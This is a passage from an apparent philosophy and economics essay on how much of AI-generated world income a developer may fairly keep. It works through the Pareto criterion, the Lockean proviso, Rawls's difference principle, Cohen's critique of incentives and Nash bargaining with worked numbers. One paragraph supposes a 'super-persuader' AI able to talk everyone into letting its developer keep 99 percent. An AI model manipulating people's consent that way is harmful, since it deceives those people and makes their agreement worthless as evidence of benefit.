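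The equal-shares benchmark constrains developers more if it applies to the economy with AI. Suppose that an equal society would have built less AI and produced 40 percent as much. The developer may then keep up to 60 percent of income, and this limit stays the same in the larger case because the benchmark grows with the economy. The 40 percent is difficult to estimate. If equality would not shrink the economy, the developer's owners could keep only an equal share each. Rawls noted that there are indefinitely many ways for everyone to gain relative to equality, and he chose among them by the prospects of the least advantaged.

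### The Lockean proviso

Some people object to dividing AI income at all because they think whoever creates a thing owns it. Such theories often include a condition that resembles the Pareto criterion. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person could come to own land by working on it, at least where there was "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso.

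In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick read Locke's proviso as a ban on acquisitions that leave other people worse off than if the thing had stayed open for all to use. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may sell it only on his own terms, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never made it. An AI developer would say that it resembles the researcher.

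Nozick's proviso lets developers keep even more than the Pareto criterion does. He excluded losses from competition, such as those of a seller whose neighbor starts making the same goods. Workers whose wages fell because AI did their jobs more cheaply would have no complaint under the proviso. In the running example, if competition cut everyone else's income from 99 units to 60, the developer could keep 94 percent of world income and still satisfy the proviso.

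His view of patents would let a developer keep less. He argued that a patent deprives people who would have invented the same thing independently, though not people who would otherwise never have had it. He therefore proposed that patents should last only about as long as independent discovery would have taken. If several firms are close to building the same AI, the first firm's exclusive claim might last only a few months.

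David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), gave the proviso a different form. His version rules out improving one's own position through dealings that leave someone else worse off than they could have expected to be in one's absence. He used it to settle what people may bring to a bargain.

This benchmark makes the limit depend on the developer's rivals. If nobody else would have built AI, everyone else's baseline is still about 99 units and the limit is about 90 percent. If a rival would have built it soon afterward and raised world income to 950, then on a strict reading everyone else's baseline is 950 and the developer may keep only 5 percent. But most of the 950 might have gone to the rival's owners, so this limit could benefit them more than the public.

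### Giving everyone a little

Bostrom and colleagues want more than for nobody to lose. One of their goals, universal benefit, is that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives, or whom the transition could harm, gets some share of the gains. Meeting this goal would not guarantee meeting the Pareto criterion. A worker who lost a job paying $30,000 and received $1,000 from an AI fund would share in the gains but still be far worse off.

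Another of their goals is epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. Under this goal, a very rich world would spend at least a tiny fraction of its resources on values that cost little to satisfy, such as a basic income for every person. They argue, in part from moral uncertainty, that if the people in charge think there is any chance they owe something to others, it would be foolish not to give it when doing so costs almost nothing.

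Whether giving away a tiny fraction satisfies the Pareto criterion depends on how rich the world becomes. If the developer owns the whole economy in the running example and gives away 0.1 percent of it, everyone else gets 1 unit instead of the 99 they had before. It would have to give away 9.9 percent to leave them no worse off, or about 1 percent in the larger case. A gift of 0.1 percent is enough only if the economy grows to at least 990 times its old size.

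Shulman and Bostrom consider a still smaller fraction for humans. They discuss conscious software that might get far more well-being out of each dollar than humans do, and propose a compromise in which such minds receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. They think this could be more than 90 percent as good for ordinary humans as having everything, because the total would be so vast. Humanity would regain its old income only after the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The case for the compromise rests on the new minds' unusual capacity to benefit, so a company's shareholders could not use the same argument.

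Bostrom and colleagues wanted recommendations that people of many political views could accept, so they asked how superintelligence should change a person's existing priorities. This method can show that a floor becomes more important as the world gets richer, but not what compromise an egalitarian and a libertarian should accept. They also note that a magnanimous future could be made likely either by many different actors each having some influence or by one enormously powerful actor being slightly generous. Either would serve their purpose, but only the first would prevent a single developer from owning nearly everything.

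### Taxes that leave nobody worse off

Jackson and Kanik show that a government choosing actual taxes has a wide range of Pareto improvements available. Their model is a competitive economy with two groups of workers, one that AI can replace and one that helps to build it. The two groups' after-tax pay always adds up to total output, so every balanced tax policy is a point on a straight line. The policies that leave neither group worse off than before form a segment of that line.

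In a simple case of their equations, the two groups are the same size and matter equally in making ordinary goods, and only the builders produce AI. When firms first adopt AI, output is 1 and each group earns 0.5. Once AI is four times as productive, output is 1.25, the builders earn 1 and the replaceable workers earn 0.25. The smallest tax on the builders that would restore the workers to 0.5, if paid to them, is 25 percent. The required tax peaks at this stage. When AI is a hundred times as productive, output is 5.05, the builders earn 5, and a 9 percent tax is enough. Splitting output equally would take a tax of 37.5 percent at the earlier stage and 49.5 percent at the later one.

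The range of acceptable policies widens as AI improves. At the earlier stage, the replaceable workers must end up with between 40 and 60 percent of output. At the later stage, they can end up with anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. So a government's promise only to leave no worker worse off would be fairly specific at the earlier stage but very loose at the later one.

Jackson and Kanik then model the AI industry as a monopoly, which is closer to the question of what a developer may keep. Just after firms begin to adopt AI, the monopolist's profit cannot cover the workers' losses, because those losses grow in proportion to each improvement in the technology, while profit grows with the square of a quantity that is still tiny. In a simulation with the same equal-sized groups, a tax on profit alone can cover the losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first adopted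 it.

A tax on the builders alone, however, is always enough in this model, so a government could protect every worker without taxing the monopolist. It could also take all the monopolist's profit, since the model protects workers at their old incomes and requires only that the monopolist not make a loss. Any tax on that profit from zero to 100 percent is therefore possible. The effect on production doesn't narrow the range, because the monopolist in the model makes the same choices at any rate below 100 percent. A tax might change a real company's decision to spend billions on research, but the model leaves that decision out.

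Requiring efficiency as well would not solve the problem. The monopolist charges too much and produces too little AI, so some change could make everybody better off. But one such change is for the workers to pay the monopolist to lower its price, which would make its owners even richer. Jackson and Kanik find that the builders are best off, after paying to protect the other workers, when the government restores competition. That is a good reason to prefer competition, but a monopolist that already has its profits would lose them, so the Pareto criterion ranks neither arrangement above the other.

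### When there is enough for everyone

Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that people will care less about their exact share when there is vastly more to divide. He assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same amount. The argument concerns what rivals would be willing to accept.

If two rivals each own half the world and total resources grow by 50 percent, an equal split gives each a gain of 0.41 on the logarithmic scale, while a 90 percent share gives a gain of 0.99. If a failed attempt to take 90 percent would leave a rival where he started, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 41 percent. If resources instead grow a thousandfold, the gains are 6.91 and 7.50, and the chance of success must be above 92 percent. It would have to be higher still if failure could mean a war that destroys everything.

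This is a strong argument for cooperating, at least for people whose well-being behaves like that, but it helps much less in deciding how to divide the gains. The rival who settles for 10 percent gains 5.30, which is also most of what he could hope for. The argument therefore gives everyone else little reason to refuse a small share, just as it gives a developer little reason to refuse an equal split.

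The running example is less symmetrical, because the developer starts with 1 unit and everyone else with 99. Cutting the developer's share from 901 units to 500 would reduce its gain from 6.80 to 6.21 and raise everyone else's from zero to 1.62. Anyone willing to add up gains across people would favor that trade, but it is not a Pareto improvement.

Drexler's logarithm also supports his argument less than it seems to. The step from 50 to 90 percent is worth 0.59 whether or not resources have grown, and it looks small only next to the huge gain from growth. He acknowledges this in a note, and argues that people facing a single, transforming decision will judge the outcomes from their position beforehand. Most people would care more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. But after the growth has happened, the rivals will judge from a richer position,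 and an owner who already has half of a rich world may again find 90 percent attractive. His argument therefore works best for agreements that people make early and cannot easily reopen.

He concedes that rivalry for status limits the argument, and that the wish for power over other people "remains problematic". He hopes for outcomes that leave almost everyone better off and almost no one worse off. If "almost no one" meant 0.1 percent of people, about eight million could end up worse off, and the outcome would fail a strict Pareto test.

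### When concentration itself does harm

A good defense of the Pareto criterion is that the calculations so far assume other people's well-being depends only on their own incomes. If living in a world where one company owns 90 percent of everything makes people worse off, then a 901–99 split harms them, and the criterion already forbids it. The strength of this defense depends on what the harm is.

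The least controversial harm is a higher cost of living. Some things, such as land in good places, stay scarce however productive AI becomes, and a very rich developer can bid up their price. Suppose that everyone else spends a quarter of their income on such things, and that prices for them rise in step with world income. In the running example, everyone else now needs about 322 units to buy what they used to buy with 99, so the developer may keep at most 67.8 percent. In the larger case the limit is 74.5 percent, and it never exceeds about 75 percent however much world income grows. This probably overstates the effect, because people can switch to other goods, but a limit based on purchasing power need not approach 100 percent as the world gets richer.

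Other harms are harder to put into figures. Suppose people dislike inequality so much that a dollar is worth less to them the more of the world the developer owns, so that it is worth 60 cents if the developer owns 40 percent. The limit then falls from 90.1 to 68.7 percent in the running example, and from 99.0 to 90.1 percent in the larger case. Even with this strong dislike of inequality, the limit would still climb toward 100 percent as total wealth grows, because enough money can make up for any concentration short of total ownership.

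The limit on a developer's share stops rising with growth only if money cannot make up for the harm. If a developer with more than half of world income could ignore courts and elections, and nobody would accept any sum to live under it, then the limit is 50 percent at every level of growth. The Pareto criterion doesn't determine that number. Someone has to show that the danger begins at 50 percent rather than at 5 or 95, and anyone able to show that could propose the cap without the criterion.

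In the extreme case, people care only about their rank. Someone who would be miserable if the developer grew any richer relative to her could veto every arrangement in which it did. The reply then proves too much, because it would let one very envious person block a change that made the other eight billion people ten times richer. A developer could fairly object that her feelings about its money should not count.

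Sen's best-known example, which Econlib describes as a problem of "nosiness", concerns preferences of this kind. In the original version, a prude would like nobody to read a book that many people think obscene, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbor enjoy it. The neighbor would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man may decide about his own reading, the neighbor reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbor, so the Pareto principle ranks the prude reading it above the neighbor reading it, and each of the three outcomes then ranks below another.

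Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, notes that economists usually measure well-being by how fully people satisfy their preferences, whatever those are. Excluding some preferences is one way out of Sen's circle. Shulman and Bostrom mention that some theories of well-being exclude sadistic or malevolent preferences, and others exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. It seems right to exclude plain envy on similar grounds. A wish not to have one's wages, vote or safety depend on one company's goodwill is different because it concerns the person's own life.

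If domination counts as a harm but envy does not, the limit depends on a factual question, which is when wealth becomes power over others. Drexler writes that a stable defense is possible even when resources are very unequal, so one party's wealth need not threaten another's security. If he is right, the developer could own nearly everything without harming anybody in this way, and counting domination as a harm would barely change the limit. He leaves the argument for that claim to other work. Shulman and Bostrom are less confident, at least about humans and digital minds. They think it is easy to describe a division that suits both sides, but harder to stop one side from dominating the other later.

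Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and the public, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime manage without it and take a larger share of national output. They also argue that most people would rather be sure of control over their own lives than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives, so people should want a fairly wide spread of power before they know who will win. This argument supports firm rights for individuals. It also requires a limit on wealth only if those rights could not survive alongside an owner of 90 percent of the world.

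It might also become hard to find out what people prefer. The usual evidence that a deal makes everyone better off is that everyone agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any person or group into almost any deal, and suggest that consent might then count only if people had their own qualified AI adviser. A developer with such a system could persuade all eight billion people to let it keep a 99 percent share, and their agreement would not be evidence that anyone was better off.

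## Rules that put the worst off first

In the running example, the Pareto criterion lets a developer keep up to 90 percent of world income and does not rank the divisions below that limit. Rawls proposed the difference principle to choose among such divisions. Under it, a society should pick the arrangement in which its worst-off group does best. The limit on a developer's share then depends on how much less AI it would build if it kept less.

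### How the difference principle chooses

Rawls's theory first requires that everyone have the same basic liberties and that desirable positions be open to all under fair equality of opportunity. Among the economies that meet both requirements, inequalities must work "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". So a government could not justify taking away people's votes by paying them more.

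Rawls explained the difference principle with a curve that starts from an equal division and shows how the poorer group fares as the other gets richer. At first both gain, because the prospect of higher rewards leads entrepreneurs to invest and innovate, which raises unskilled workers' pay. Past some point, further gains at the top come at the expense of the bottom. The principle selects the peak of the curve, where the poorer group has the most it can get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* notes that total wealth may keep rising beyond the peak, even as the poor lose.

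Rawls wrote that applying the rule does not essentially depend on how well off people would be under equality, so nobody has to estimate a baseline of what the world would have earned without AI. Applying it requires identifying the worst-off group and knowing what it would prefer, but not comparing what a dollar is worth to a poor person and to a billionaire. A developer that already holds 901 of the 1,000 units has no veto, because Rawls accepted that his principle can require changes that make the rich poorer when an arrangement is unjust.

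Rawls identified the worst off by income. He first suggested unskilled workers, or people with less than half the median income, and later the lowest income class among those who do their share of the work. People who could work but refuse to, "where there is much work available", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, must support themselves. If AI takes most jobs, there will not be much work available, and unemployment would be no reason to exclude anyone from the worst off. Rawls also wrote for a single, more or less self-sufficient society, so applying his difference principle to world income extends it beyond the case he wrote it for.

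Economists usually call the rule maximin, because it maximizes the minimum. Rawls avoided the name because it also refers to a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which he used in a separate argument.

### When it yields a number

So far, the running example has held world income at 1,000 units whatever the rule. Suppose instead that the world earns 1,000 only if the developer keeps the entire surplus of 900, and that the surplus shrinks as the developer keeps less. Let *k* be the fraction of the surplus that the developer keeps, and suppose that each 1 percent cut in *k* shrinks the surplus by ε percent. The elasticity ε measures how strongly developers respond to rewards. If ε is 0.25, halving *k* shrinks the surplus by 16 percent. If ε is 1, halving *k* shrinks it by half.

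Everyone else receives the remaining fraction, which comes to

(1 − *k*) × 900 × *k*^ε.

Now raise *k* by 1 percent. The surplus grows by ε percent, while everyone else's fraction of it shrinks by *k*/(1 − *k*) percent. They gain as long as ε is the larger number and lose once it is the smaller, so they do best when the two are equal:

ε = *k*/(1 − *k*), which gives *k* = ε/(1 + ε).

The best rate to take from the developer is therefore 1 − *k*, or 1/(1 + ε).

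| ε | Developer keeps (% of surplus) | Developer's income | Everyone else's income | Developer's share of world income | Same, larger case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 65 | 743 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 121 | 580 | 17% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 226 | 324 | 41% | 49% |

These limits are far below the 90 percent that the Pareto criterion allows. As the economy grows and pre-AI incomes become a negligible part of it, the developer's share approaches ε/(1 + ε) rather than 100 percent.

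The formula also counts benefits that never appear as profit. Suppose AI brings everyone else one unit of benefit through lower prices for each unit of profit the developer makes. If ε is 0.25, the developer may keep 40 percent of its profit, which is still 20 percent of the total surplus.

The value of ε for AI is unknown. Economists estimate similar elasticities for ordinary taxpayers from how reported incomes change after a tax change, but no company has yet earned a windfall from AI. In Jackson and Kanik's model, ε is effectively zero, but the model leaves out the decision to invest in research. The windfall schedule's top rate of 50 percent would raise the most revenue from a firm earning nearly all of world income if ε were close to 1. If ε were 0.25, a top rate of nearly 80 percent would raise more.

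Overestimating ε can cost everyone else more than underestimating it. If the true value is 0.25, a government that believed it was 1 would let the developer keep half, and everyone else would lose 21 percent of the surplus they could have had. If the government believed it was 0.1, they would lose only 7 percent. The developer probably knows more than anyone else about how it would respond, and it profits if the government overestimates ε.

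Setting the developer's share slightly too low or too high causes nearly equal losses for everyone else. They lose about 5 units if the developer keeps 15 percent of the surplus instead of the ideal 20, and about 4 if it keeps 25 percent. Rawls would still prefer 15 percent, because he thought it worse for the rich to gain at the expense of the poor than for a society to miss some gains that both could have had.

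The elasticity also depends on when the government sets the rate. Before anyone builds the data centers, investors can put their money elsewhere, so ε may be high. Once the data centers are running, a heavy levy would hardly reduce their output. A government that applied the formula only then would leave the developer almost nothing, and investors who foresaw this would not build them. Rawls's account of distribution avoids this problem, because he held that what people do depends on what the public rules promise them, and that a just outcome honors those promises. A government following him would fix the rate in advance, as a windfall clause does, and keep to it.

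Using a constant ε means assuming that the developer responds to its percentage however large the sums become. The developer might instead want a certain amount of money. If it would build the same AI for any reward of at least 50 units, the worst off would do best when it kept exactly 50, which is 5 percent of world income in the running example and 0.5 percent in the larger case. The developer's share would then fall as the world got richer, whereas under the Pareto criterion it rises.

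This analysis measures well-being by income alone. If building AI more slowly also lowers the risk of disaster, the worst off might prefer a higher rate than the formula gives, because the added safety would make up for part of the lost surplus.

### Gains that never reach the bottom

The formula works because every change in the developer's share changes what everyone else gets. Suppose that, beyond some point, the developer can use its AI to make things that only its owners enjoy and that no government can tax.

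| Arrangement | Developer | Everyone else | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 500 | 29% |
| B | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| C | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

Rawls's statements of the principle point to different answers. In his opening summary, inequalities are just only if they bring compensating benefits for everyone, and in particular for the least advantaged. The extra inequality in B and C brings everyone else nothing, so only A is just. Elsewhere he wrote that one person's gain, however large, is no improvement under the principle unless the other person gains too. On that reading all three arrangements are equally just, and the developer may keep 95 percent.

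He also described a "lexical" version, now usually called leximin. It first makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, then, if that leaves a choice, does the same for the second worst-off group, and so on up to the richest. Leximin favors C rather than merely permitting it, because the developer gains and nobody else loses. In that case, the only limit on the developer's gain is how much its AI can produce.

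Philosophers call a society close-knit if a change in one group's prospects always changes every other group's. Mandle (2014) points out in *Chain connection* that the changes need not go in the same direction. The world in the table is not close-knit, because everyone else has 500 throughout. *Close-knitness* (2015), an entry in the same Cambridge reference work on Rawls, suggests that in such cases his phrase "everyone's advantage" can mean only that every group gains or at least none loses. When gains never reach the worst off, this is the same as the Pareto criterion.

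Rawls doubted that leximin would ever matter. He argued that if the rich gain a great deal, a society can surely find a way to pass some of it on to poorer groups. His argument is convincing wherever a government can tax the gains. Between A and C, the developer gains 9,300 units, and a 1 percent levy would give everyone else another 93. The argument is much weaker if no government can reach the developer's new wealth, or if that wealth consists of things that have no buyer.

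### When there are people in the middle

With three or more groups, the poorest can gain while people slightly above them lose. The table gives the income of a typical person in each group.

| | Owners | Professionals | Laborers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 35 | 20 |
| AI helps everyone | 100 | 45 | 30 |
| AI replaces professionals | 100 | 32 | 30 |

Rawls called a society chain-connected if gains to the best off that raise the prospects of the worst off also raise the prospects of everyone in between. The move from the first row to the second is consistent with chain connection, but the move from the first to the third is not. The move to the third row might happen if AI did the work of lawyers and accountants and a tax on its owners paid for a basic income. Because the professionals would lose, the change would fail the Pareto test, but it would satisfy the difference principle.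 Rawls accepted this, writing that when chain connection fails, people who are better off should not have a veto over benefits for the least favored.

Chain connection also affects whether the difference principle is an egalitarian rule. In *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, Shenoy and Martin (1983) proved that when a society has only two groups, maximin picks the most equal of the Pareto-efficient divisions. The poorer group gets at least as much under maximin as under the most equal efficient division. The gap between the groups is also at least as wide under maximin, so the richer group gets at least as much too. If either group got strictly more, the most equal efficient division would not be efficient, so the two divisions must be the same.

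The result that maximin picks the most equal efficient arrangement extends to any number of groups if chain connection holds and inequality is measured as the gap between the richest and the poorest, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose one efficient arrangement gives owners 100, professionals 40 and laborers 30, and another gives them 60, 50 and 25. Maximin picks the first, because laborers get 30 instead of 25. A rule that chose the most equal efficient arrangement would pick the second, because the gap between top and bottom is 35 instead of 70. Owners' income is two thirds higher under maximin than under the equality rule.

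Shenoy and Martin recommended replacing maximin with the efficient-and-most-equal formula, partly because critics had associated maximin with an extreme fear of risk. The new formula puts efficiency first, although it sounds stricter about inequality. Of the arrangements above, only C is efficient, so the formula selects C rather than A, and the developer keeps 95 percent.

Rawls believed that if chain connection and close-knitness hold, everyone benefits at each step toward the ideal arrangement. Hun Chung of Waseda University summarizes his argument against this in *Would Helping the Poor Benefit Everybody?*, published by The Journal of Politics. In an example that shows the problem, everyone starts with 10.

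| | Owners | Middle group | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Transition | 30 | 11 | 9 |
| Late stage | 40 | 18 | 15 |

The middle group and the poorest always rise or fall together, so the society is both chain-connected and close-knit. The difference principle selects the late stage, but the poorest must first drop from 12 to 9, which is less than they had under equality. AI could plausibly follow this path. In Jackson and Kanik's monopoly model, the workers' losses come before the monopolist has enough profit to cover them. Someone who spent her last years in the transition would get no benefit from the late stage, even though a calculation of the poorest group's long-run prospects would count that benefit in full.

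In Chung's other example, the poorest receive 12 at both the early and late stages, and everyone else is richer in the late one. Maximin ranks the two stages equally, while leximin breaks the tie in favor of the late stage. But if the poorest received 11.99 at the late stage, leximin would favor the early one, where the owners have 20 instead of 40. *Would helping only the least advantaged benefit society as a whole?* (2022), a summary of the work from Chung's university, calls this switch a violation of Aristotle's principle that we should treat like cases alike.

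### A billion dollars and a penny

Rawls raised the same objection in section 26 of his book. It seems extraordinary, he wrote, that the justice of giving the better placed another billion dollars should depend on whether the least favored gain or lose a penny. He compared this to the problem with a gambler's rule of always avoiding the worst possible result. A gambler who follows it would choose a bet that pays either a millionth of a dollar or one dollar over a bet that pays either nothing or a million dollars, whatever the odds.

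He answered that such cases will not arise. Nobody can move money between groups in every combination, and in a society that protects equal liberties and fair opportunity, the higher rewards of the better off presumably cover the costs of training or meet the needs of organizations. As more people become educated, competition for the best positions tends to reduce those rewards. He concluded that great disparities will not last in a competitive economy with an open class system.

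The smooth curves he drew make this answer harder to defend. Near the peak of such a curve, large gains at the top go with tiny gains at the bottom. With ε at 0.25, raising the developer's fraction of the surplus from 19 to 20 percent gives it another 7.5 units and everyone else about 0.2. Raising it from 20 to 30 percent would give the developer 79 more units, but the principle forbids this because it would leave everyone else with 15 fewer. Neither trade is as lopsided as a billion dollars for a penny, but the ratio between the developer's gain and the change for everyone else grows without limit as the steps get smaller and closer to the peak.

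AI might also produce the extreme case. Suppose the developer has 121 units, everyone else has 580, and the developer could build another system that adds 9,000 but refuses to unless it can keep all of the gain except a dollar a year for each other person. If the refusal is sincere, the deal satisfies the difference principle, and the developer's share of world income rises from 17 to 94 percent. The principle would forbid the same system if it cost each other person a dollar.

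Rawls's reasons for dismissing such cases fit talented people better than they fit the owners of machines. More education brings more surgeons and managers, which pushes down their pay, but it does not affect the income of someone who owns the world's data centers. Growiec and colleagues expect that kind of income to make up nearly all of a fully automated economy. Rawls's appeal to competition does apply when an industry has several comparable firms. If a rival would build the system for half the reward, the government need not accept the developer's terms, and the extreme case disappears. His answer is a poor one when a single firm leads the industry.

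Rawls's theory also limits gains at the top in a way that does not depend on incentives. In discussing chain connection, he assumed a maximum gain for the most favored, because larger gains would have unjust effects on the political system even if the difference principle allowed them. He did not say where the maximum lies. For a developer with 94 percent of world income, this limit would probably matter more than the difference principle.

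The difference principle may also not have been meant for such a world. Rawls held that questions of justice arise when resources are moderately scarce and people are similar enough in their powers that nobody can dominate the rest. A very rich world could still meet the first condition, because people would still make conflicting claims to what it produces. But a developer that could ignore everyone else's united opposition would violate the second, and it would have little reason to accept the difference principle or any other fair terms.

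### Why not a guaranteed minimum?

A developer might propose a comfortable guaranteed income for everyone and no limit on what it keeps beyond that. Because the guarantee is fixed, the developer's share could rise toward 100 percent as the economy grew. The case for choosing the difference principle over such a floor is weaker than the case for having a floor.

Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, wealth or place in society. He argued that people in this position should guard against the worst case if they cannot estimate the odds, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he later conceded that this reasoning does not establish the difference principle against rivals that protect basic liberties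 and guarantee a decent minimum. A person who is sure of the minimum no longer faces an intolerable outcome. AI makes the concession more important because a richer world can more easily provide a minimum that nobody would find intolerable.

Rawls's remaining arguments concern how people regard their society. Under the difference principle, the rich gain only in ways that also benefit the poor. But once a government has paid for the floor, further growth can go entirely to the rich, and the poor may conclude that society has left them behind. He feared a discouraged underclass that depends on welfare and withdraws from politics.

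That is a reasonable fear about a world in which one company owns nearly everything, but larger payments may not remove it. In the running example with ε at 0.25, everyone else has 580 units, and 481 of them come from the surplus. If those units arrived as transfers from the developer, most people would depend on it for most of their income even under the difference principle. Rawls favored either market socialism or what he called a property-owning democracy, in which productive wealth is widely held. Either would reduce the developer's share at its source, so less of everyone else's income would have to come from its payments.

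### Cohen's objection to incentives

In the formula, developers receive a share because they would build less without it. *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (Cohen 1992) questions this kind of justification. Cohen notes that liberals tend to accept that inequalities are justified when they benefit the badly off, but he doubts that large rewards for the talented are necessary in the sense this requires. He compares people who withhold their work for higher pay to a kidnapper, who makes it necessary to pay a ransom.

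In *The Pareto Argument for Inequality*, Cohen (1995) applied this to an argument that the political philosopher Brian Barry had found in Rawls. The argument begins with equality, because nobody deserves the talents they were born with. Its next step is that some unequal arrangement would make everyone better off, so insisting on equality would be irrational. The following numbers illustrate Cohen's reply.

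| | Talented | Untalented |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 10 | 10 |
| Unequal | 30 | 12 |
| Equal and richer | 21 | 21 |

Both groups prefer the unequal arrangement to the equal start. But the talented produce the same total of 42 in the last two rows. If they were willing to do the same work for 21, the untalented could have 21 instead of 12, and everybody would still be better off than at the start. The unequal arrangement is the only way to improve on 10 and 10 because the talented demand 30. Cohen thought that people who accept the argument's first step, that talent is luck, cannot consistently endorse rewarding it.

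Cohen did not object to paying people extra for real burdens. In a passage that a reader quotes in Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)* (2009), he says that if the work of the talented is sufficiently more arduous, paying everybody the same would be unfair to them. An AI researcher who works eighty hours a week could therefore earn more than a colleague who works forty without violating equality as Cohen understood it.

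His distinction matters for a developer because ε does not show whether it produces less because it needs the money to do more or because it chooses to hold back. Suppose the developer could produce the full surplus of 900 units if it kept 20 of them to compensate its people for their effort and its investors for their sacrifice. With ε at 0.25, it demands 120 and produces less. Under the difference principle, that demand counts as a fact about the world, and everyone else is left with 580 units. If the developer accepted 20 and built as much as it could, everyone else would have 979, and its share of world income would be about 2 percent instead of 17.

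### Replies to Cohen

Barry anticipated Cohen's charge of inconsistency. He argued that Rawls can treat the freedom to choose one's occupation as a basic liberty, which takes priority over the difference principle. A talented person may then decline a job that pays 21 but accept it if it pays 30, and on Barry's view only coercion or moral pressure could get her to take it at 21. *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* (Fisher and McClennen 2011) endorses this reply. The reply is strong against any scheme that assigns people to jobs, but weaker against Cohen, who wanted people to choose freely, with a sense of justice that makes 21 acceptable to them.

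The appeal to occupational freedom is also a better defense for an engineer than for a company. An engineer who would rather teach than train AI models is choosing how to spend her life. Taxing a shareholder who wants a 20 percent return instead of 5 does not force an occupation on anyone, because the shareholder is choosing where to put money. Most of a developer's windfall would go to its shareholders, so occupational freedom justifies only a small part of it.

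Fisher and McClennen also reply that if 21 for each group is possible, so is some arrangement in which the talented do better and the untalented do no worse, such as 25 and 21, and that it would be irrational to prefer the equal one. But if the talented can produce the extra 4 units, Cohen may ask why they should not share them, since 23 for each would then be possible too. The untalented also gain nothing from the move to 25 and 21, so a strict reading of the difference principle gives no reason to make it. Fisher and McClennen argue more convincingly that the original argument supports only the most equal of the efficient arrangements, and does not justify a jump to one in which the talented have eight times as much as everyone else, even if both groups gain.

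The most practical reply is that the equal and richer arrangement may not be available. Rawls let principles of justice depend on general facts of economics and psychology, and one such fact is that people respond to pay. A trained researcher could do the same work for less, but she might never have trained if the pay had been ordinary. Investors are even harder to persuade, because they can move their money to another industry or country, and one company's sense of justice does not bind its rivals. A government that set its rate as though developers shared Cohen's ideals would probably get less AI and leave the worst off with less.

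That is a good reason to use the developers' actual ε when setting a rate, but it does not show that they deserve what they keep. The limit can also change, because a developer's demands are not fixed like the cost of electricity. If public opinion, competition or an agreement among firms made developers content with less, ε would fall, and so would the largest share that the difference principle lets them keep.

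A developer that signs a windfall clause whose schedule would leave it at most 53 percent of world income gives a little evidence that it would keep building without the prospect of more. The evidence is weak while the windfall is improbable and the promise costs almost nothing. It would be much stronger if the developer confirmed its promise when it was about to earn the money and still had the next system to build.

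## Dividing the gains by bargaining, contribution or claim

Under the difference principle, the developer's share depends on how much it demands before it will build. Bargaining theory uses both sides' preferences to work out the deal that two equally rational parties would reach. It picks a single division of the gains, which the Pareto criterion does not.

### The Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain by cooperating. He gave each a utility scale, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers, and set it to zero at the outcome where they fail to agree. He set four conditions for a reasonable deal. No other available deal should leave both people better off. If their positions are mirror images, they should gain equally, because Nash assumed that they bargain equally well. If they would choose a deal from a wide range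 of options, they should still choose it when some of the rejected options are removed. Changing the units of either scale should not change the deal, because the units are arbitrary.

The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. Nash proved this by choosing units so that each person gains exactly 1 at that deal. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because drawing lots between such a deal and the original one would, at some odds, give a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no gains add up to more than 2. In the larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only the deal where each person gains 1. The condition about disappearing options makes it the answer for the original set too.

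In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, and the product of their gains, 60, is higher than in any other trade. If they also had money, and the points were dollars, they would move only the goods that are worth more to the other person. Together they would gain $18, and a cash payment would leave each of them with $9 of it.

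The version with money fits the running example if each side values every extra unit of income equally, however much it already has. Suppose also that neither side can get any of the surplus without the other's agreement. If the developer ends up with *d* units, it gains *d* − 1 and everyone else gains 901 − *d*. These gains add up to 900, so their product is largest when each is 450. The developer then gets 451 units, or 45.1 percent of world income. In the larger case it gets 4,951, or 49.5 percent.

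The result changes if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as in Drexler's essay. The developer's gain is then ln *d*, because it started with 1 unit, and everyone else's is ln((1,000 − *d*)/99). An extra unit for the developer raises its gain by 1/*d* and lowers everyone else's by 1/(1,000 − *d*). The product is largest when these two changes cancel out in proportion to the gains, which happens when

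*d* × ln *d* = (1,000 − *d*) × ln((1,000 − *d*)/99).

At 264 units the left side is 1,472 and the right side is 1,476, but at 265 the left side is larger. The developer therefore gets about 264 units, or 26.4 percent, and everyone else gets 736.

The developer does worse on this scale because it starts with less. A party that starts with little has the most to lose, relative to what it has, if the talks break down, so it settles for less. The developer's income rises 264-fold, while everyone else's rises a little more than sevenfold. A developer that started with 10 units, leaving 90 for everyone else, would get 355 units, while one that started with a hundredth of a unit, about $8 billion, would get 177.

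### Equal sacrifices

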